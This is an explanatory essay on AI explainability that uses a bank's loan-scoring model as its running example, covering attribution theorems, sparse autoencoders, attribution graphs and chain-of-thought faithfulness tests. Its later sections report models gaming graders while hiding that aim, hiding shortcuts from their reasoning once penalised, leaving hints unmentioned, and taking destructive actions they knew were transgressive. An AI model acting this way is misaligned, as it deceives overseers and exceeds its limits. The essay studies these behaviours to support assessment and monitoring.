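Better software will not remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that, for some questions about a model, certain attribution methods cannot be relied on to do better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

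- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference applicants.
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if it were the only one.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the input in question can vary over a range around the applicant's value, and some of the reference values fall outside the part of that range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and very differently further away. Moderately complex neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

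To see the idea behind the proof, suppose debt, in dollars, is the model's only input. The applicant owes $20,000 and scores 45%, and the reference applicants average 10%. Completeness requires the method to give debt 35 points. But two models could both give 45% at $20,000 and average 10% over the reference applicants, while risk at $20,000 rises with debt in the first and falls in the second. Paying off $1,000 would then lower her score under the first model and raise it under the second. Debt gets 35 points either way, so she cannot tell from the attribution which model she is dealing with.

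Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour, such as a score that rises with debt. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it reports no such behaviour when it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over all the models allowed, the two add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

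The bank's model may behave better than the worst case. To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed often.

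The theorem doesn't apply to the four-number loan model, whose inputs are only yes or no. Anyone can check that model by reading the table.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When some inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that shares add up. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes the situation Rudin describes, in which different models fit the data about equally well.

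Total debt and monthly repayments are a likely example. One model may rely mostly on debt and an equally good one mostly on repayments. If the bank retrains its model each year, a faithful ranking could put debt first one year and repayments first the next, even though applicants' behaviour has not changed. The bank could avoid this by reporting the two as tied, or as a single reason, but its answer would be less specific. Having many good models to choose from gives Rudin hope of finding a legible one, but it also makes rankings less stable.

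Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model many times to find out. In their example, the model has ten inputs and its output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank can easily run a simple scoring model that many times. If the applicant asks how much debt she would have to pay off, the bank can rerun her application with $1,000 less debt each time until the score falls below 30%.

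## Explaining a deep neural network from its internals

The bank can rerun the model to find out how much debt the applicant would have to pay off, but not how the model got from her application to the 45%. For explainability, the engineer needs a description of that mechanism. If the model is a deep neural network, the obvious place to look is inside the network.

### Why full access is not enough

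A neural network is made up of small formulas called neurons, and the number a neuron passes to the next layer is its activation. With full access, the engineer could record every weight and activation behind the 45%, but the record could run to billions of numbers, with no labels to mark which neurons deal with missed payments. There may not be any neurons that deal only with those.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

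### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose one layer of the bank's network has two neurons but has to represent three facts: missed payments, high debt and a recent change of address. The engineer can plot the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper. The network could give each fact an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the sheet, with 120 degrees between the arrows:

- missed payments: (1, 0)
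- high debt: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recent move: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several facts are true of an applicant, the layer's activations are the sum of those facts' arrows. To read a fact back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that fact's arrow and adds the results. For an applicant with missed payments only, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for missed payments is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for high debt is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

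| True of the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading: missed payments | Reading: high debt | Reading: recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| High debt | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Missed payments and recent move | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

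Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show when sharing works. If only one fact is true, the next layer can recover it perfectly by treating negative readings as zero, a step that many networks include. If two are true, the reading for each is only 0.5. If all three are true, the arrows cancel out, so an applicant with all three problems looks the same in this layer as one with none.

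Training can still favour this arrangement when the facts are rare. If each fact were independently true of 5% of applicants, two or more would be true of only about 0.7%. Giving each neuron its own fact would avoid the confusion but leave no room for the third. Elhage and colleagues saw both outcomes in small networks that had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the networks represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

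An engineer who looks only at neuron 1 and sees 0.5 can't tell whether the applicant has high debt or has recently moved. Switching the neuron off would not help much either, because that disturbs the readings for all three facts. The engineer has to look for directions across many neurons, without knowing in advance which directions matter or how many there are.

### A warning from image models

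Saliency maps were an earlier attempt to explain deep networks. They are attributions for images, highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. Many looked convincing because they traced the outline of the object.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and made the maps again. Everything a network learns in training is in its weights, so a map that reflects what it learned should change when the weights do. Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two of the methods that failed this test. A map can look right because it picks out edges in the picture.

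Later tests narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that left the network's gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes. The paper also found that one measure of explanation quality depended on how the researchers randomised the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results also depend on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this.

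The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and the bank could apply it to any explanation tool a supplier offers. The engineer would scramble the weights in a copy of the scoring model and run the tool on the same applicant's new score. If the tool still listed missed payments first, its explanation might reflect the application rather than the model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

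### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to separate them again. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on a language model from Google, roughly as follows:

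1. **Record activations.** They ran 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and collected the activations from one of its 26 layers.
2. **Build a dictionary.** The autoencoder has 32 entries for every number in the layer's activations, or 73,728 in all. Each entry is a direction, which researchers call a *feature*.
3. **Train it to rebuild the activations from a few entries.** Depending on the setting, about 80 to 320 features are active at a time.
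4. **Label the features.** People, or another language model, look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those passages have in common.

In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and zⱼ is how strongly feature j is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between them.

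The penalty on active features can stop the dictionary from matching the network's own concepts, even though it is meant to help. For example, the applicant with missed payments and high debt has activations (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original arrows rebuilds these by activating two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has a fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild them with that entry alone, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours a combined feature, and the "missed payments" feature stays inactive for everyone who also has high debt.

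Something similar happens in real models. Shi and colleagues describe a feature that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature responds to that word instead. An engineer who read only the passages that activate the S feature would miss this exception.

### Testing sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions so that they could check the results. As in real data, some directions appeared much more often than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the ones that appeared most often, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild the activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

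They then held some parts of each autoencoder at or near random starting values, trained the rest on a real language model, and compared them with fully trained versions. The partly random versions scored about as well: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. Shi and colleagues point out that the remaining parts still learned from real data, and that a test on one specific mechanism did distinguish trained from random dictionaries. Even so, a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that the features are the network's own.

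Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results in practical work. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which they could not match simpler methods, including plain prompting, at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. In another, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did better on some individual datasets but worse on average than logistic regression on the same activations, whether the data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training data.

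Combining features with the attribution methods banks already use doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that attributions to features predicted the effect of inserting a feature better than chance, but not the effect of removing one. A bank would need to predict the effect of removal to know whether a refusal depended on missed payments. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that studies differ so much in their assumptions, goals and settings that overall conclusions about how well sparse autoencoders work are hard to draw.

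### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features would not tell the engineer how they combined to produce an output. An attribution graph is an attempt to show this for a single input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which works on language models:

1. **Train a replacement.** Researchers train features to reproduce what each layer's neurons *do* to the information passing through, where a sparse autoencoder reproduces only the activations at one point. They substitute these features for the neurons.
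2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add an "error node" wherever it differs from the original. These nodes make the output match, but nobody can interpret them.
3. **Hold attention fixed.** Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between words. The researchers copy its pattern from the original model and don't try to explain it.
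4. **Calculate the links.** The contribution of one feature to a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the connection weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6.
5. **Prune and group.** Software removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the output. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
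6. **Intervene in the original model.** The graph describes the replacement, so researchers change the corresponding activations in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

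The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut.

The researchers then intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output words that weren't capitals. The strongest evidence came from replacing the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, which changed the output to "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model actually used the state as an intermediate step.

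Other researchers found a very similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model, in a study cited by *ADAG* (2026). *ADAG* also describes software that automates the slow work of labelling the graph. Anyone can now make such graphs for some popular open-weights models with the tools announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is a success chosen from many attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. Even for those prompts, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

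Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps in several ways, mostly on a smaller model with 18 layers:

- The uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.
- On average, 61% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, travelled through features all the way from the prompt. The other 39% passed through at least one error node.
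- The influence of one feature on another, according to the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature (1 would be perfect agreement).
- Changes to the replacement and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Holding attention fixed can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. If the bank asked a language model to choose the main reason for a refusal from a list, the engineer might likewise find a feature active on the chosen option but not learn why the model chose it.

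None of these percentages measures how much of the model researchers understand. The difficulty is illustrated by the Jacobian lens, a newer technique that underlies the research in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It calculates a direction for each word from how changes in the activations affect the chance that the model will produce that word, immediately or later. According to Shi and colleagues, the part of a concept's representation that the technique isolated typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Yet when the researchers swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. An explanation could therefore cover 90% of the activity and still miss most of what matters, which a much smaller explanation could capture.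 Shi and colleagues had found no independent replication of this work, which used Anthropic's own unreleased models.

### Use in laboratories' safety assessments

A partial account can still help a developer looking for dangerous behaviour, because one worrying mechanism is enough to justify further investigation. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to score well with the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' known flaws, and to keep this aim secret. One feature related to those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the flaws was that the graders gave higher scores to poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that feature and related ones, the probability of such a verse fell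 from about 48% to 12%.

The same model recommended chocolate in soup, another habit the graders supposedly rewarded. Most of the influence on that recommendation came from ordinary recipe features, and little came from the hidden aim. A team that had found only the first mechanism would have been wrong to assume it explained all of the model's odd behaviour. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which a bank investigating an unexplained refusal would not.

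Anthropic has since used these methods on its commercial models. It tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes the methods behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

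These findings about particular behaviours are useful, but they depend on the labels being right, and Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason to check the labels. Outsiders can't repeat the analyses without access to the models.

### Must a short, true explanation exist?

Barez and colleagues distinguish between "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to fully understand a network's mechanisms, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims to develop methods that help with specific safety tasks. Researchers disagree about the ambitious aim partly because nobody knows whether a large network has an explanation that is both true and short enough for a person to follow.

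There is no general guarantee that a deep neural network has a short explanation in familiar terms. Suppose a model scores loan applicants using 20 yes-or-no facts about each one, which allows 1,048,576 combinations. If the scores were all unrelated, the shortest complete description of the model would be a table with over a million entries. A useful model's scores must follow some regularities, because it has to score combinations that were not in its training data. But there could be ten regularities or ten million, and they may not match any concept that bankers use.

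Optimists can point to the Dallas mechanism, which is simple, has survived direct tests and appears in models from different companies. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may behave like a noisy version of a much larger one in which every concept has its own neuron. If so, the parts would be understandable, though there would be a great many of them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, which also studies mechanisms that nobody designed. Biologists explain a great deal about organisms without a short description of any whole organism.

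The pruning results are less encouraging. On one example, Ameisen and colleagues measured how complete the graph remained as they removed more of it:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to understand than one with 236, but it accounts for much less, and both graphs cover only a single acronym. Explanations may also generalise poorly. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no single feature active for all twelve.

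These failures could be due to the tools, since a better method might find fewer and more general parts, so they don't prove that short explanations are impossible. The evidence so far suggests that some narrow questions about a large network have short, true answers. The Dallas example doesn't prove that every question does, and there is little reason to expect a short, true explanation of the whole network. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to any summary that leaves things out.

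### What an assessor could accept today

An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about a specific claim. Suppose the bank uses a language model to draft refusal letters, and the supplier claims that a letter mentions missed payments because the model found them in the applicant's file. Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature, and the table applies them to this case.

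| Claim about missed payments | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about them | A program that uses the activations predicts them better than one that doesn't |
| The information is accessible | A stated type of program reads it to an agreed accuracy |
| The supplier has found the network's own direction for them | The method recovers known directions in artificial tests, and repeated runs on the real model agree |
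| The features can stand in for the activations | The letters stay the same after the substitution |
| The model uses the feature | Suppressing it changes the letters through the route the supplier described |
| The account describes the mechanism | It correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used in developing it |

The first four can all be true of information that does not affect the letter, so evidence of explainability in NIST's sense has to include the last two.

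To test them, the assessor could choose 100 applications that the supplier hasn't seen. The supplier would predict in writing how suppressing the feature for missed payments, or replacing it with the one for high debt, will affect each letter. The assessor would then make these changes in the original model and count the correct predictions. As a control, the assessor would also make changes of the same size along random directions. If those remove mentions of missed payments just as often, the feature doesn't explain why the letters mention them.

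The supplier should also report how many applications produced no usable account, and how much of the influence in the others passed through error nodes. A labelled list of features or an attractive graph should not count without such tests. If the supplier passes, the assessor can record that the bank has a tested description of one mechanism for letters like those in the sample. The language model's explanation of why it wrote a letter is separate evidence and needs separate tests.

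For the 45% itself, the bank would do better to use a legible scoring model, which comes with a tested explanation that covers every applicant. Nobody can yet provide one for a large network. If the bank chooses the network anyway, its record of that choice should also list the questions about a refusal that it can no longer answer.

The bank also needs access to the model's internals to run the tests. Neither its engineer nor its assessor can suppress a feature if they can see only the model's text output. The contract would have to let the assessor intervene in the model on the supplier's premises, or the bank could run an open-weights model on its own computers.

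## Checking a language model's account of its own reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that the model used two routes at once, one that approximated the sum and another that worked out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

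The school method does lead to 95, so the model's account was a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, but it wasn't the rationale. This mismatch doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right and also taught it to write about addition the way people do, but nothing in training required its description to match its method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other language models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, which is also very different from carrying the 1.

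The bank has the same problem if a language model drafts its refusal letters, because the model can write a fluent reason for any refusal. A separate scoring model produced the 45%, so the language model's explanation of that score is a guess unless the bank supplies details of how it was calculated. An account of the language model's own reasoning could cover, at most, how it wrote the letter.

Even that depends on when the model gives the explanation. An explanation written after the letter can't have affected what the letter says. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, can affect the answer because the model reads its earlier words as it produces later ones. It is therefore more plausible as a rationale, but it may still leave out something that affected the answer.

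### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Run the model without the hint and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, and run the model again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The test works because the tester knows part of the answer's true cause in advance. If only the hint differed between the two runs and the answer changed, the hint caused the change.

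Suppose the bank takes 200 past refusals and asks its language model to pick the main reason for each from four candidates. The bank then adds a line to every file stating that the branch manager blames a short credit history, and asks again. In 50 cases the model switches to that reason, and in 20 of those its reasoning mentions the manager. The acknowledgement rate is 20/50, or 40%. In the other 30, the reasoning presents the short credit history as the model's own conclusion from the file.

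With only 50 switches, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 28% and 54%. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the bank should repeat some of the runs without the hint to see how many answers switch by chance.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer credited to an authority, and found that these swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the approach to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended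 to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer account isn't necessarily more complete.

### Newer models, and two ways of counting

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint similar to Chen and colleagues'. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with a written hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

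It also depended on the kind of hint and the method used to count acknowledgements. Young's main method had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. The second method searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, second method |
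|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why the bank has to decide in advance whether a mention is enough or the reasoning must also rely on what it mentions. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. A model could mention the branch manager in the first line of its chain of thought and then present the manager's reason as if it came only from the file.

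The bank can't apply a published figure to its own model either. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies used different judging criteria, and the model may have changed between them.

By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young regards this as suppression. The prompt may instead explain the gap, since it asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most things. Either way, an assessor who reads only the final answers will miss influences that appear in the reasoning.

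### Hints in the applicant's file

In most of these tests, the hint is part of the user's question, but the bank's model would get most of its information from the applicant's file, which it might fetch with a software tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions that a person could answer either way, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which answer the user would prefer. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history.

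The researchers counted a chain of thought as complete only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than the user's message, and when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user's message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the hint in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated

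U = F × (1 − V)

Here F is the share of answers that follow the preference, V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, and U is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. OLMo's U was low for evidence from tools because the model rarely followed such evidence. On every model, U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for evidence from tools than for evidence in the user's message.

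An instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, silent adoption of evidence in the user's message rose, so the narrower gap didn't mean that the reasoning had become more complete. The bank should plant its hints in the file, where the real information arrives, and test any such instruction before relying on it.

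### Editing the reasoning

A hint test detects causes missing from a model's chain of thought, but it doesn't show whether the reasons stated there affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the chain of thought and let the model continue from it. Young describes early work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied substantially from task to task.

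The bank's assessor could stop the model before it starts the letter, replace "missed payments" with "high debt" throughout its reasoning, and let it finish. If the letter gives high debt as the reason, the written reasoning influenced it. If the letter still gives missed payments, the reasoning may have had no effect, or the model may have used the file to correct the altered reasoning. Removing the missed payments from the file as well would help separate these possibilities. The assessor needs an interface that allows such edits, and the bank should agree on this with the supplier before signing.

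### Training a model to give better-looking reasons

A developer who dislikes what a chain of thought reveals could penalise the model for writing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

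*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts increased in proportion to these features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

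Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from a single small experiment.

The result makes sense because training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, and a penalty based on the text falls whether the model stops taking shortcuts or only stops mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

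Rewarding explanations for being convincing carries the same risk. Suppose the bank's supplier trains the letter-writing model on loan officers' ratings of how convincing its reasons are. The officers haven't compared the reasons with the scoring model, so they rate a false reason as highly as an equally plausible true one. The ratings will rise, but they will no longer be evidence that the reasons are true. It would be safer to reward reasons that match what the scoring model does when the bank reruns the application, and to keep a separate set of tests that the supplier never trains on.

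Developers can also change training so that the answer depends more on the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares four ways of doing this on arithmetic problems with hints, some of which were wrong. All four substantially increased how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. One also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong, which suggests that the model relied less on the hints. Arithmetic has a single right answer and short steps, so the method may not carry over to refusal letters.

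### When written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still help people notice that something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Young cites, argue that chains of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful.

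Google's figures support them. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned about 89% of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading the reasoning would usually have had something to find. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor could catch most harmful influences on such a model by reading its reasoning, but an applicant could not rely on that reasoning to learn everything that affected her letter.

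The structure of language models is also a reason to expect their written reasoning to show more of their actual reasoning on long tasks. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing each word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least part of its actual reasoning is in the text.

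Models are becoming able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra can do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, where the text couldn't show it. AISI's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

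On short tasks, a model's reasoning may add little to what a monitor can already see. Gema and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge whether answers had been tailored to the user. When it could read the reasoning behind the answers, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and had no clear effect when the evidence came from a tool. For a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

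The table lists conditions that make a chain of thought more likely to be faithful, and compares them with the bank's letter-writing model.

| Condition that favours faithfulness | The bank's case |
|---|---|
| The task is too long for the model to do without writing | Picking a reason from a short file is probably too easy |
| The influence is explicit and in the user's message | The file arrives through a tool, and the model has to infer much of what it means |
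| Nobody trained the model to make its reasoning look good | Only the supplier or developer knows, so the bank should ask |
| Training made the answer depend on the written steps | The bank should ask for test results on letters, since arithmetic is a different task |
| The reader sees the full reasoning | Some developers show customers only a summary |

### What the bank can offer as evidence

Without further tests, a chain of thought is evidence of what the model wrote before it answered, and the bank should keep it for that reason. It may also contain an argument that people can check. If it includes a calculation of the applicant's debts as a share of her income, an officer can redo the calculation to see whether it is right, regardless of what influenced the model.

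A mention of a factor in the model's stated reasoning is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the reasoning refers to the applicant's postcode as a sign of risk, the bank has good grounds to stop the letter and investigate. If it never mentions the postcode, the assessor has learned very little about whether the postcode mattered, and should change the postcode and run the model again.

The bank therefore shouldn't offer a chain of thought as proof that the stated reasons produced the letter, or that nothing else influenced it. After a hint test, it can make a narrower statement, such as "In 50 cases where a planted note changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the note in 20." This result applies only to this version of the model, this kind of file and this kind of note, so the bank has to repeat the test when any of them changes.

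The language model's reasoning is no evidence about the 45%, however sensible it sounds. The bank should take the reasons for the score from tests on the scoring model, have the language model put them into words, and check that the finished letter contains those reasons and no others.

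## Testing whether explanations improve trust and decisions

An explanation can be true and still not help the loan officer who reads it. Suppose the bank has confirmed that two missed payments raised this applicant's score the most, and the screen now lists them next to the 45% score. The bank hopes the list will help officers notice when a score is wrong.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI to make its logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Only tests on people, not tests of the model, can show whether clinicians or loan officers actually do so and whether they make better decisions as a result.

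### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure at least three things. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Acceptance, which researchers call reliance, is behaviour, such as following the system's recommendation. Accuracy is how often the final decision is right.

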